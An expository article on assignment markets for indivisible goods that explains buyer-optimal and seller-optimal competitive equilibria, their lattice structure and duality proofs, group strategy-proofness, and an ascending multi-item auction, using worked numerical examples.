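# Buyer-optimal and seller-optimal equilibria in markets with indivisible goods, and when mechanisms that select them are group strategy-proof

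## What are equilibria and truthful mechanisms in a market for indivisible goods?

Indivisible goods are goods that people trade whole or not at all, such as houses, used cars, building sites or jobs. Economists model a market for them as a set of buyers and sellers who exchange the goods for money. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and an allocation at which every agent gets what it likes best at those prices and the market clears. Most of these markets have more than one equilibrium. In a large class of them, one equilibrium is best for every buyer and another is best for every seller. Economists call these the buyer-optimal and seller-optimal equilibria. They matter for the design of auctions and matching schemes because a rule that always selects the equilibrium that is best for one side gives the agents on that side no reason to lie about their preferences, provided each of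 them trades at most one item. This guarantee extends to groups of agents who lie together, but only in a sense that needs careful definition.

### Buyers, sellers and prices

Shapley and Shubik presented the standard model about half a century ago, in *The Assignment Game I*, as a market in private homes. Each seller j owns one house and has a reservation price cⱼ, the lowest price they would accept. Each buyer i wants one house and values seller j's house at vᵢⱼ dollars. These numbers are personal valuations, not estimates of the market price. If the two trade at price p, the buyer gains vᵢⱼ − p and the seller gains p − cⱼ. The gains add up to vᵢⱼ − cⱼ at any price, so the price only determines how they split the total. If vᵢⱼ is below cⱼ, no price suits both and they do not trade.

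The model assumes unit demand, meaning that each buyer wants at most one item, and unit supply, meaning that each seller supplies at most one. The same mathematics covers a labour market in which firms are the buyers, workers are the sellers, salaries are the prices, and no worker can take two jobs.

The other big assumption is quasi-linear utility, which means that an agent's utility equals the value of the goods it receives plus its money. Wealth then has no effect on demand. If the prices of two houses both rise by 50,000 dollars, a buyer may drop out of the market but will not change which house they prefer. Shapley and Shubik thought this assumption was easiest to defend for open marketplaces, where many people trade for others, with other people's money. Under imperfectly transferable utility, an agent still prefers more money to less, but a dollar need not add the same utility at every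 level of wealth. The same 50,000 dollar rise could then make a buyer switch from the larger house to the cheaper one. Schlegel's *The Structure of Equilibria in Trading Networks with Frictions* distinguishes imperfectly transferable utility from frictions, which are taxes, fees and other costs that make it matter which trade an agent's money comes from, as well as how much it receives in total.

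Now suppose that every item carries a price tag. A buyer's demand at these prices is the set of options that give them the largest gain, where the options are each single item (with gain vᵢⱼ − pⱼ) and buying nothing (with gain 0). Usually one option is strictly best, but ties can happen, and then the demand contains several. Prices and an allocation form a competitive equilibrium when three conditions hold:

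- every buyer gets an option from their demand;
- no two buyers get the same item;
- no price is below the seller's reservation price, and an item that stays unsold has a price exactly equal to it.

The last condition covers the sellers. A seller strictly wants to sell at any price above their reservation price, so an unsold item with such a price would mean that supply exceeds demand. Many authors call this equilibrium a "Walrasian equilibrium". Núñez and Rafels, in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*, set all reservation prices to zero for simplicity. This loses nothing essential, since only the differences vᵢⱼ − cⱼ affect who should trade with whom.

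### One item for sale

Suppose a seller with a reservation price of 0 has one item, and three buyers value it at 10, 8 and 5. The equilibrium prices are those from 8 to 10, because buyer 1 is then willing to pay and buyers 2 and 3 are content to go without. At a price of 6, buyers 1 and 2 both want the item, but only one can have it. At 11, no buyer wants it, but the seller wants to sell.

Demange and Gale (1985), in *The Strategy Structure of Two-Sided Matching Markets*, give the general condition. Write v₁ for the highest value, v₂ for the second highest and c for the reservation price. If v₁ is at least c, then p is an equilibrium price exactly when

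max(v₂, c) ≤ p ≤ v₁.

A reservation price of 9 in the example would therefore shrink the price range to 9–10. If c is above v₁, there is no sale, and the price is c by convention.

The lowest of these prices is the outcome of a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or the reservation price if that is higher. An English auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, ends at essentially the same price. At the highest equilibrium price, buyer 1 pays the full amount the item is worth to them, so the seller gets all the gain from trade.

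Demange and Gale see two difficulties in using competitive equilibrium to allocate goods, and both arise with just one item and three buyers. First, there are several equilibria, and there may be no fair way to choose among them. Here, buyer 1 wants the price to be 8 and the seller wants it to be 10. Second, somebody may be able to change the price by lying. How serious this is, and for whom, depends on which equilibrium price the auctioneer has promised to use. The table gives the price of item A under three possible promises, when everyone is truthful and when one person lies.

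| Price the auctioneer uses | Everyone truthful | Buyer 1 reports a value of 8.01 | Seller reports a reservation price of 9.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest equilibrium price | 8 | 8 | 9.99 |
| Midpoint of the range | 9 | 8.005 | 9.995 |
| Highest equilibrium price | 10 | 8.01 | 10 |

Under the lowest price, buyer 1 gets nothing out of the lie and the seller gets 1.99. Under the highest price it is the other way round. The midpoint looks like the fair compromise, but it gives both of them a reason to lie. (The odd cents are there because of ties. If the seller claimed a reservation price of exactly 10, buyer 1 would be indifferent and might walk away; if buyer 1 claimed a value of exactly 8, the item might go to buyer 2.)

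Under the lowest-price rule, no buyer acting alone can gain by misreporting their value. For any buyer, let m be the highest number among the other buyers' reports and the seller's reservation price. Whatever this buyer reports, they either get the item and pay m or get nothing and pay nothing. Their report determines which of these happens but does not affect m. By reporting truthfully, the buyer gets the item when their value is above m and does not get it when their value is below m, which is what they would have chosen anyway. The seller's position is different because the seller's own report can set the price.

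### Mechanisms, and what it means for one to be truthful

A mechanism is a function M that takes a list of reported preferences, one entry per agent, and returns an allocation, which specifies who gets which item and at what price. Demange and Gale imagine a referee who collects every trader's demand and supply, computes an outcome, and distributes the items. An equilibrium-selecting mechanism always returns a competitive equilibrium of the reported market. Pérez-Castrillo and Sotomayor (2017), in *On the Manipulability of Competitive Equilibrium Rules in Many-to-Many Buyer-Seller Markets*, call it a competitive equilibrium rule. If people lie, the outcome is an equilibrium for the preferences they reported, but it may not be one for their true preferences.

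The buyer-optimal mechanism always picks the equilibrium that is best for the buyers, which in the basic market is the one with the lowest prices. It has several names, including "minimum Walrasian equilibrium price mechanism" (*Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, 2026). The seller-optimal mechanism picks the equilibrium that is best for the sellers, which in the basic market is the one with the highest prices.

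To state the incentive properties exactly, let u be the list of everyone's true utility functions and let u′ be a list of reports. A mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every u, for every agent i, and for every u′ that differs from u only in the entry of agent i,

uᵢ(M(u)) ≥ uᵢ(M(u′)).

Both sides of the condition use the true utility function uᵢ, because lying doesn't change how an agent values the outcome. The condition must hold for every u, so even an agent who knew all the other reports in advance could not gain by lying. As Kivinen and Tumennasan (2021) note, this means that telling the truth is a weakly dominant strategy, one that is never worse than lying, whatever the others do.

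For groups there are two versions. A mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof if, for every u, for every non-empty group S, and for every u′ that differs from u only in the entries of members of S, there is a member i of S with

uᵢ(M(u)) ≥ uᵢ(M(u′)).

In words, no joint lie makes every member strictly better off. The quantifier "there is a member" comes last, so the member who fails to gain can differ from lie to lie. For item A under the lowest-price rule, truthful reports give buyer 1 a gain of 2 and buyer 2 a gain of 0. If buyer 2 pretends to value the item at only 5, the price falls to 5 and buyer 1's gain rises to 5, but buyer 2 still gains 0. If buyer 1 instead pretends to value it at 0, buyer 2 wins at a price of 5 and gains 3, but buyer 1's gain falls to 0.

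A mechanism is strongly group strategy-proof if there are no u, no group S and no u′ (again differing from u only inside S) such that

uᵢ(M(u′)) ≥ uᵢ(M(u)) for every i in S, with strict inequality for at least one of them.

Under strong group strategy-proofness, a joint lie counts as a successful manipulation if it helps at least one member of the group and hurts none. When buyer 2 claims a value of 5, buyer 1 gains 3 more and buyer 2 is no worse off, so the lowest-price rule is not strongly group strategy-proof, even with a single item. Weak group strategy-proofness rules out only manipulations in which every member gains. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, remark that the distinction becomes essential once private goods are involved. It matters in the auction because a losing bidder does not care what the winner pays,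 and so can help the winner without being worse off.

The strong version is often too demanding. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) cites a result by Bogomolnaia and Moulin for agents who each want one item and find every item either acceptable or not. In that setting, no deterministic mechanism can be strongly group strategy-proof and always reach a Pareto-optimal allocation, one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. From here on, "group strategy-proof" alone means the weak version. A mechanism can also have any of these properties for only one side of the market, in which case the definition applies only to buyers and groups of buyers, or only to sellers and groups of sellers.

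All of this assumes that members of a group cannot pay each other. If buyer 1 could give buyer 2 one dollar for claiming a value of 5, both would be strictly better off, and even the weak property would fail. Demange and Gale acknowledge that this restriction limits their result.

Every group strategy-proof mechanism is also strategy-proof, because a single agent is a group of one, but the converse fails. Barberà and colleagues give the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms as an example of strategy-proof rules that groups can manipulate. A VCG mechanism charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. In the auction of item A, buyer 1 deprives buyer 2 of an item worth 8 to buyer 2 and so pays 8, which is also the lowest equilibrium price.

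With one item, group strategy-proofness for the buyers follows easily from individual strategy-proofness. Only one buyer can get the item and the others gain 0, so two buyers can never both strictly profit from a joint lie. With two items, two buyers who lie together can each get one, so group strategy-proofness needs its own proof.

### Three buyers and two items

Adding a second item to the auction gives the smallest market that shows most of what can happen. Items A and B belong to different sellers, each with a reservation price of 0. Three buyers each want one item and value the items as follows.

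| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Buyer 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Buyer 3 | 5 | 3 |

At a price of 4 for each item, all three buyers prefer A, so these prices are not an equilibrium. Buyer 1 would gain 6 from A and 2 from B, buyer 2 would gain 4 from A and 3 from B, and buyer 3 would gain 1 from A and lose 1 on B. If the price of A rises to 7 and B stays at 4, buyer 1 still prefers A (a gain of 3 against 2), buyer 2 now prefers B (3 against 1), and buyer 3 buys nothing because either item would bring a loss. These prices, with A going to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2, are a competitive equilibrium. Prices of 9 for A and 8 for B are too high. Buyer 1 takes A and the others buy nothing, so B stays unsold at a price above its reservation price of 0, which the definition rules out.

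One can also ask which assignment of items to buyers creates the most value, leaving prices aside. This is the assignment problem, a standard problem in operations research. Here there are six ways to sell both items:

| Buyer of A | Buyer of B | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 + 6 = 11 |

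Selling only one item yields at most 10, so the best assignment gives A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2, for a total of 17. The equilibrium at prices 7 and 4 produced the same assignment.

In this market, we can find the answer by giving each item to the buyer who values it most, but this does not work in general. An example in Shapley and Shubik has three agents on each side. The gains from the possible partnerships are 5, 8 and 2 for the first agent on one side, 7, 9 and 6 for the second, and 2, 3 and 0 for the third. Every agent on the other side would produce the largest gain with the second agent, who can have only one partner. Choosing the most valuable partnership first, the 9, and then doing as well as possible with the rest gives 9 + 5 + 0 = 14. The best total is 8 + 6 + 2 = 16, which leaves out the most valuable partnership.

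Finding the best assignment for the three buyers doesn't determine what they should pay. The buyers are rivals, so prices that suit buyer 1 might come at the expense of buyer 2. Why, then, should there be a single equilibrium that every buyer likes at least as much as any other, and another that every seller likes at least as much as any other?

Demange and Gale found it rather surprising that buyers could safely reveal their valuations, since people who buy houses usually hide theirs. The argument for item A relied on the winner having no influence over the price. With several items, a buyer's report could conceivably shift demand from one item to another and change prices indirectly, so we need a proof that no buyer or group of buyers can exploit this.

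The last question is how far the results extend to real markets, where buyers have budgets, some want several items, and some traders both buy and sell. When agents trade several goods, even the existence of an equilibrium depends on conditions such as gross substitutes, which means that a buyer who demands a good still demands it when only the prices of other goods rise. An agent who trades more than one item may also gain by lying.

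## Why is there an equilibrium that all buyers prefer and another that all sellers prefer?

Buyers often disagree about which of two equilibria is better. In the market with three buyers and two items, prices of 7 for A and 3 for B are an equilibrium, and so are prices of 6 for A and 5 for B. Buyer 1 buys A in both and prefers the second, while Buyer 2 buys B in both and prefers the first. But A at 6 and B at 3 is also an equilibrium, and it gives each buyer the lower of their two prices. In any market where nobody trades more than one item, any two equilibria can be combined in this way, which is why there is an equilibrium that is best for all buyers.

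### The equilibria of the three-buyer market

Suppose that A goes to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2, which is the assignment with the highest total value. Write p for the price of A and q for the price of B. These prices are an equilibrium if nobody wants to change their purchase:

- buyer 1 likes A at least as much as B or nothing, so 10 − p ≥ 6 − q and p ≤ 10;
- buyer 2 likes B at least as much as A or nothing, so 7 − q ≥ 8 − p and q ≤ 7;
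- buyer 3 is content to buy nothing, so p ≥ 5 and q ≥ 3.

Together the conditions are

5 ≤ p ≤ 10, 3 ≤ q ≤ 7, 1 ≤ p − q ≤ 4.

No other assignment can be part of an equilibrium, as explained below, so this is the complete set. Its graph is a rectangle with two opposite corners cut off. At the price pairs in the missing corners, one item is so cheap compared with the other that buyers 1 and 2 would both want it.

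| Prices of A and B | Buyer 1's gain | Buyer 2's gain | Gain of A's seller | Gain of B's seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 and 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 3 (item-by-item minimum of the two above) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 and 5 (item-by-item maximum) | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 and 3 (lowest of all) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 and 7 (highest of all) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The minimum and the maximum both satisfy the conditions, since their price differences are 3 and 2. This holds in general because every condition limits either a single price or the difference between two prices, and taking the maximum or minimum preserves both kinds of limit. For example, if p ≤ q + 4 and p′ ≤ q′ + 4, then the larger of p and p′ exceeds the larger of q and q′ by at most 4. Taking the maximum can violate a limit on the sum of two prices. The pairs (8, 3) and (5, 6) both satisfy p + q ≤ 11, but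 their maximum (8, 6) does not. Such a limit arises when somebody wants two items only as a package, which unit demand rules out.

A set of price vectors is a lattice if it contains the item-by-item maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Here the lowest member is (5, 3) and the highest is (10, 7). Lower prices on every item cannot hurt a buyer, and higher prices on every item cannot hurt a seller, so (5, 3) gives the buyer-optimal equilibrium and (10, 7) gives the seller-optimal one.

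### The assignment game and its dual

Shapley and Shubik, whose paper appeared in 1971, found the equilibria of any such market by studying the assignment problem. Let aᵢⱼ be the gain that buyer i and seller j can create together, which is vᵢⱼ − cⱼ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let xᵢⱼ be the fraction of item j that buyer i gets. The problem is to choose numbers xᵢⱼ ≥ 0 that

maximise Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

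subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every buyer i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every item j.

This is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and the constraints are all linear. It allows fractional values of xᵢⱼ even though houses are indivisible, but there is always an optimal solution in which every xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1.

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with one variable for each constraint of the first. Here the dual has a number bᵢ ≥ 0 for each buyer and a number sⱼ ≥ 0 for each seller, and the problem is to

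minimise Σᵢ bᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼ

subject to bᵢ + sⱼ ≥ aᵢⱼ for every buyer i and every seller j.

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest value of the dual equals the largest value of the original. In the three-buyer market, both are 17. For instance, the equilibrium at prices 7 and 4 gives the buyers gains of 3, 3 and 0 and the sellers gains of 7 and 4. These gains add up to 17 and satisfy the constraints of the dual.

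We can interpret a dual solution's bᵢ as buyer i's gain and sⱼ as seller j's gain, which makes the price of item j cⱼ + sⱼ. In an optimal assignment, the gains of each trading pair add up to at least aᵢⱼ, and everyone else's gains are at least 0. If any of these inequalities were strict, the gains of all agents would add up to more than the assignment is worth, which the duality theorem rules out. So each trading pair splits exactly aᵢⱼ, and agents who do not trade gain nothing. Buyer i therefore gains exactly bᵢ, and no other item would give them more because bᵢ ≥ aᵢⱼ − sⱼ for every item j. An unsold item has sⱼ = 0, so its price is its reservation price cⱼ. The prices and the assignment therefore form a competitive equilibrium.

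The converse also holds. In any equilibrium, the agents' gains satisfy the dual constraints because each buyer gets their favourite option, and these gains add up to the value of the equilibrium assignment. No assignment can be worth more than a sum of gains that satisfies the dual constraints, so the equilibrium assignment must maximise total value and the gains must solve the dual. This is why checking one assignment was enough in the three-buyer market. If several assignments are optimal, every list of equilibrium prices forms an equilibrium with each of them, so the assignment and the prices can be chosen separately.

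Shapley and Shubik were mainly interested in the core, the set of outcomes that no group of agents could improve upon by trading only among themselves. This looks like a stricter test than equilibrium, since a group may include any mixture of buyers and sellers and may share its money in any way it likes. But the best that a group can do is to split into trading pairs and pool the proceeds. If no pair can do better by itself, no larger group can either, and the condition for pairs is exactly the dual constraint. The core and the set of equilibria therefore coincide. In most market models the core is larger and approaches the set of equilibria only when there are many traders; here the two are equal even with a handful. (The core is not a full theory of bargaining, as Shapley and Shubik admit. All the sellers together could refuse to sell, and the core gives them no credit for that threat.)

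Duality also gives a short proof of the lattice property. Any two dual solutions, (b, s) and (b′, s′), can be combined into a third by giving every buyer the larger of their two gains and every seller the smaller of theirs. For any buyer i and seller j, if the seller's smaller gain is sⱼ, the new gains add up to at least bᵢ + sⱼ, which is at least aᵢⱼ. If it is s′ⱼ, they add up to at least b′ᵢ + s′ⱼ, which is also at least aᵢⱼ. The same optimal assignment is compatible with both original solutions, so each trading pair's gains add up to exactly aᵢⱼ in both. The solution that gives the buyer more therefore gives the seller less, and the pair's new gains still add up to aᵢⱼ. Repeating this step leads to an equilibrium in which every buyer gets the most, and every seller the least, that they get in any equilibrium.

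In Shapley and Shubik's example with three houses, the sellers' reservation prices are 18,000, 15,000 and 19,000 dollars. The lowest equilibrium prices are 21,000, 20,000 and 19,000, and the highest are 23,000, 21,000 and 20,000. If all prices rise by the same amount, each buyer still prefers the same house, so the increase can continue until a buyer drops out of the market. Competition among buyers mostly restricts the differences between prices. It restricts the general price level much less, and all buyers prefer that level to be lower.

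### Matching when wealth matters

The duality argument assumes quasi-linear utility. When a dollar is worth more to one agent than to another, their gains can't be added into a meaningful total for a linear programme to maximise. Demange and Gale showed in 1985 that the equilibria still form a lattice without this assumption.

In the model, each agent's utility depends on whom they trade with and how much money they pay or receive. Let fᵢⱼ(b) be the amount of money that buyer i must receive to reach utility b when buying from seller j. It is usually negative, because buyers pay. Let gᵢⱼ(s) be the amount that seller j must receive to reach utility s when selling to buyer i. With quasi-linear utility, fᵢⱼ(b) = b − vᵢⱼ and gᵢⱼ(s) = s + cⱼ. In general, these functions only have to be continuous, strictly increasing and defined for every utility level. Each agent also has a fixed utility from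 staying unmatched.

An outcome consists of a matching, which gives each agent at most one partner, and a utility bᵢ or sⱼ for every agent. It is stable if

- unmatched agents get their unmatched utility, and nobody gets less than that;
- fᵢⱼ(bᵢ) + gᵢⱼ(sⱼ) = 0 for every pair that trades, so that the seller receives what the buyer pays;
- fᵢⱼ(bᵢ) + gᵢⱼ(sⱼ) ≥ 0 for every other pair.

If the sum were negative for some pair, the two could leave their current partners, trade with each other, and both reach a higher utility. With quasi-linear utility, the last condition is the dual constraint bᵢ + sⱼ ≥ vᵢⱼ − cⱼ.

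When sellers care only about the price, stable outcomes are the same as competitive equilibria. *Core and Competitive Equilibria with Indivisibilities* (Quinzii, 1984) proves a more general version for economies where people may sell one house and buy another. Instead of quasi-linearity, it assumes that enough money can make up for anything and that nobody would give up all their money to exchange their own house for a different one.

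The model of Demange and Gale also covers cases in which both sides care who their partner is. In these cases, stable outcomes may exist that no prices support. In an example by Quinzii, two men and two women each have one unit of money, and each man's favourite woman ranks him second. Suppose each person has a single price and each man marries his favourite. Both women would then prefer the other man, and the woman whose husband has the higher price can afford to switch (both can if the prices are equal). If each woman marries her favourite instead, the same happens with the roles reversed. In such markets the payment has to depend on the pair, as when a worker asks for a higher salary at a firm they dislike.

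### The decomposition lemma

Take two stable outcomes. Let b and s be the buyers' and sellers' utilities in the first, and b′ and s′ their utilities in the second. Let B be the set of buyers who strictly prefer the first outcome (bᵢ > b′ᵢ), and let S be the set of sellers who strictly prefer the second (s′ⱼ > sⱼ). The decomposition lemma states that the buyers in B trade with the sellers in S in both outcomes.

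1. Every buyer i in B has a partner in the first outcome. Their utility there is higher than b′ᵢ, which is at least their unmatched utility.
2. This partner, seller j, belongs to S. Because i and j trade in the first outcome, fᵢⱼ(bᵢ) + gᵢⱼ(sⱼ) = 0. Because the second outcome is stable, fᵢⱼ(b′ᵢ) + gᵢⱼ(s′ⱼ) ≥ 0. Since bᵢ > b′ᵢ, the buyer's term is smaller in the second sum than in the first, so the seller's term must be larger. Hence s′ⱼ > sⱼ.
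3. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged shows that every seller in S has a partner in the second outcome, and that this partner belongs to B.
4. Different buyers have different partners, so step 2 implies that S has at least as many members as B. Step 3 implies that B has at least as many members as S. The sets are finite, so they are equally large, and in both outcomes their members trade only with each other.

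Step 2 is the main step of the proof. A buyer who strictly prefers the first outcome must trade there with a seller who strictly prefers the second, because otherwise the two would have had a reason to deviate from the second outcome together. By symmetry, buyers who strictly prefer the second outcome trade with sellers who strictly prefer the first. Agents who are indifferent trade with each other or not at all.

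The equilibria at (7, 3) and (6, 5) illustrate the lemma. Buyer 1 prefers (6, 5) and buys from the seller of A, who prefers (7, 3). Buyer 2 prefers (7, 3) and buys from the seller of B, who prefers (6, 5). Everyone has the same partner in both equilibria, but the lemma also covers cases where the matching changes.

### Why each side agrees

To combine two stable outcomes in the buyers' favour, let the buyers who strictly prefer the second outcome have their partners from that outcome, and let all other buyers keep their partners from the first. No two buyers end up with the same item, because the buyers who switch trade with the same group of sellers in both outcomes. Combining two arbitrary matchings in this way could assign the same item to two buyers.

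Every buyer now gets the higher of their two utilities, and every seller gets the lower of theirs. The new outcome is also stable. For any buyer i and seller j, the seller's utility is the same as in one of the two old outcomes, and the buyer's is at least as high as it was in that outcome, so fᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ is still at least 0. Swapping the roles of buyers and sellers gives another stable outcome, in which every seller gets the higher of their two utilities.

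So the stable utilities form a lattice. The functions f and g are continuous, so the limit of a sequence of stable outcomes is also stable, and the lattice has a largest and a smallest element. One gives every buyer their highest stable utility, and the other does the same for every seller.

The lemma also implies that the two sides have opposed interests. Suppose every buyer likes one stable outcome at least as much as a second. If a seller strictly preferred the first, that seller's partner would have to strictly prefer the second, but no buyer does. The buyer-optimal equilibrium is therefore the worst equilibrium for every seller, and the seller-optimal equilibrium is the worst for every buyer.

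The lemma also implies that anyone who is unmatched in one stable outcome gets exactly their unmatched utility in all of them. Suppose a buyer has no partner in one stable outcome but is strictly better off than unmatched in another. They strictly prefer the second outcome, so by the lemma they have a partner in both, which is a contradiction. Economists call this result the rural hospitals theorem, after the version for doctors and hospitals, in which a rural hospital that cannot fill its posts in one stable matching cannot fill them in any other. In the three-buyer market, buyer 3 gains nothing even at the lowest prices, where A costs 5, exactly what it is worth to them.

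Each side of a market can agree on a best outcome even without money. Gale and Shapley proved in 1962 that when men and women are matched without payments, and nobody is indifferent between two partners, there is a stable matching that every man likes at least as much as any other stable matching, and one that every woman likes at least as much as any other. Roth (1982) reviews this theorem in *The Economics of Matching*.

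### Where existence comes from

All these results compare stable outcomes, so they would be vacuous if none existed. With quasi-linear utility, existence is easy to prove because the linear programme always has a solution. Demange and Gale rely on three earlier papers to establish existence in their general model.

Crawford and Knoer sketched a proof in 1981, using a process of salary adjustments that Roth compares to the repeated marriage proposals of Gale and Shapley. Gale's 1984 proof uses combinatorial topology and allows a buyer's choice between items A and B to depend on the price of a third item.

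Like the linear programme, Quinzii's proof from the same year uses fractional assignments. It starts with a utility level for each agent and the amount of money that agent would need, together with each possible item, to reach it. Suppose that several overlapping groups could each afford their members' utility levels, and that the groups can be weighted so that the weights of those containing any given agent add up to 1. The weighted average of the groups' assignments is then a fractional assignment that costs no more than all the money in the economy. Any such fractional assignment is an average of whole ones, at least one of which must cost no more than the average, so all the agents can reach their utility levels together. By a theorem that Scarf proved in 1967, this property implies that a core outcome exists.

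These last two proofs show that an equilibrium exists but don't give a practical way to find it. *Competitive Equilibria in Two Sided Matching Markets with Non-transferable Utilities* (Alaei, Jain and Malekian, 2010) gives a constructive proof that builds the equilibria of a market from those of smaller markets with one agent removed.

Demange and Gale also make a full-range assumption: with the right payment, an agent can get any level of utility from any match. So fᵢⱼ(b) and gᵢⱼ(s) exist at every utility level, and a suitable payment can always make an agent indifferent between two partners. Demange and Gale call this assumption rather strong. In a labour market, it requires every worker to be willing to take any job if the salary is high enough, and every firm to be willing to hire any worker if the salary is low enough, possibly below zero. That is only reasonable if all the workers are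 at least minimally qualified for all the jobs.

The assumption is less restrictive for buyers and ordinary goods. Alaei and colleagues observe that equilibrium prices always lie between 0 and the price at which the buyer would rather go without. The utility function's shape outside that range does not affect the equilibria, so one can extend it to cover all values. Schlegel does not use the assumption in a more general model.

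### What happens when another buyer arrives

Adding a buyer never helps the existing buyers or hurts a seller, and adding a seller never helps the existing sellers or hurts a buyer. This holds if we compare the buyer-optimal equilibria before and after the addition, or the seller-optimal equilibria before and after. It can fail if we compare a seller-optimal equilibrium with a buyer-optimal one. If prices were at their highest equilibrium level before a buyer joined and are at their lowest afterward, the existing buyers may well be better off.

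Demange and Gale derive the result from a version of the lattice argument. They represent the market without the newcomer by keeping the newcomer present but with an unmatched utility so high that the newcomer would refuse any trade. The full-range assumption ensures that such a level exists when the sellers' reservation utilities are fixed. Suppose each buyer gets the better of their utilities in the buyer-optimal outcomes with and without the newcomer. This combined outcome is stable in the market without the newcomer. It therefore cannot be better for any buyer than the buyer-optimal outcome of that market, so none of the old buyers gained from the newcomer's arrival.

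Buyer 3 in the example has this effect without buying anything. If buyer 3 left, the conditions p ≥ 5 and q ≥ 3 would disappear, and the lowest equilibrium prices would fall from 5 and 3 to 1 and 0. Buyer 1's gain would rise from 5 to 9 and buyer 2's from 4 to 7. The highest equilibrium prices would stay at 10 and 7, because they are limited by what buyers 1 and 2 are willing to pay.

Shapley and Shubik found the same thing in a horse market that the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk invented in 1891. It has eight sellers and ten buyers, and five horses sell at a price between 21 and 21.50 dollars. The buyer with the sixth-highest valuation, 21 dollars, doesn't get a horse. Without this buyer, the lowest equilibrium price would be 20 dollars. Shapley and Shubik remark that such a buyer helps the sellers and might try to charge them for it.

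*Monotone Comparative Statics for Equilibrium Problems* (2022) extends the result from the two extreme equilibria to the whole set of equilibria. In a labour market, adding firms shifts the set of equilibrium payoffs down for firms and up for workers.

### The shape of the equilibrium set

With quasi-linear utility, the average of two equilibrium price lists is also an equilibrium price list, because the solutions of a linear programme form a convex set. Wealth effects can destroy this property and can also make the right assignment depend on the price level.

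*Interior Points in the Core of Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Roth and Sotomayor, 1988) gives an example with two agents on each side, so there are only two ways to match everybody. For one possible pair, the first partner needs u − sin u in money to reach utility u. Another pair has a similar wavy function, and all the other functions are straight lines. The first agent's utility in stable outcomes ranges from 0 to 4π. One matching is stable between 0 and π, the other is stable between π and 2π, and then the pattern repeats. The stable outcomes for each matching therefore fall into separate pieces.

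Schlegel seems to be mistaken in citing this example as evidence that the equilibrium set can be disconnected even when everyone has at most one partner. The pieces belonging to the two matchings meet at π, 2π and 3π, where both matchings are stable. Roth and Sotomayor also use an unpublished result by Gale to construct a continuous path of stable outcomes from any stable outcome to any other that every agent on one side likes at least as much. Every stable outcome therefore has such a path to the buyer-optimal one, so the set is connected. The example does show that without quasi-linear utility, an optimal assignment no longer has to fit all equilibrium prices. Moving from the buyers' best equilibrium to the sellers' best may therefore require people to change partners along the way.

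## How are the lowest and highest equilibrium prices found?

An auctioneer can find the lowest equilibrium prices by starting low and raising the prices of items that too many buyers compete for. Demange, Gale and Sotomayor (1986), in *Multi-Item Auctions*, turned this idea into an auction that ends exactly at those prices when each buyer wants one item and has quasi-linear utility.

### The ascending auction

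Suppose that all values and reservation prices are whole numbers. The auction starts with every item at its reservation price and then repeats the following steps:

1. Every buyer reports their demand at the current prices, including all ties.
2. The auctioneer looks for an overdemanded set of items, which is a set X such that more than |X| buyers want only items in X. A buyer who would be equally happy with another item, or with nothing, does not count.
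3. If there is such a set, the auctioneer picks a minimal one (one that contains no smaller overdemanded set) and raises the price of each item in it by 1. If there is none, the auction ends.

In the three-buyer market, the auction takes five price rises.

| Prices of A and B | Buyer 1 wants | Buyer 2 wants | Buyer 3 wants | Minimal overdemanded set | Buyers' gains plus prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
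| 0 and 0 | A | A | A | {A} | 23 |
| 1 and 0 | A | A or B | A | {A} | 21 |
| 2 and 0 | A | B | A or B | {A, B} | 20 |
| 3 and 1 | A | B | A or B | {A, B} | 19 |
| 4 and 2 | A | B | A or B | {A, B} | 18 |
| 5 and 3 | A | B | A, B or nothing | none | 17 |

At prices of 2 for A and 0 for B, only buyer 1 will accept nothing but A, and only buyer 2 will accept nothing but B, so neither item is overdemanded by itself. But three buyers each want one of the two items, so both prices rise until buyer 3 is willing to buy nothing.

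The last column shows the sum of buyers' gains and prices, which the dual linear programme minimises. Raising each price in X by 1 lowers the gain of each buyer who wants only items in X by 1 and adds |X| to the sum of prices, so the total falls whenever X is overdemanded. The total ends at its minimum, 17. Economists call it a Lyapunov function.

### Why the auction stops at the right prices

When the auction stops, every buyer can get something they want. By Hall's theorem, people who each have a list of acceptable items can all receive different items from their lists if and only if the lists of any k people contain at least k different items in total. The buyers who would rather buy an item than get nothing meet this condition, because if any k of them wanted fewer than k items in total, those items would be an overdemanded set and the auction would still be running.

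This may not be an equilibrium, because an item could be left unsold at a price above its reservation price. To rule that out, we need to show that the auction never raises any price above its level in the lowest equilibrium prices, p\*. Suppose no current price is above its level in p\*, and the auctioneer is about to raise the prices of the items in a minimal overdemanded set X. Let Z be the set of items in X whose prices have already reached their levels in p\*, and suppose Z is not empty.

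- More than |X| buyers want only items in X. At most |X| − |Z| of them want only items in X that are outside Z, because otherwise those items would form a smaller overdemanded set. So more than |Z| of these buyers want something in Z.
- Now compare the current prices with p\*. The items in Z cost the same, the other items in X cost more, and nothing else is cheaper. At p\*, these buyers would therefore want only items in Z.
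- More than |Z| buyers would then compete for |Z| items, which is impossible in an equilibrium. So Z must be empty, and the price rise is safe.

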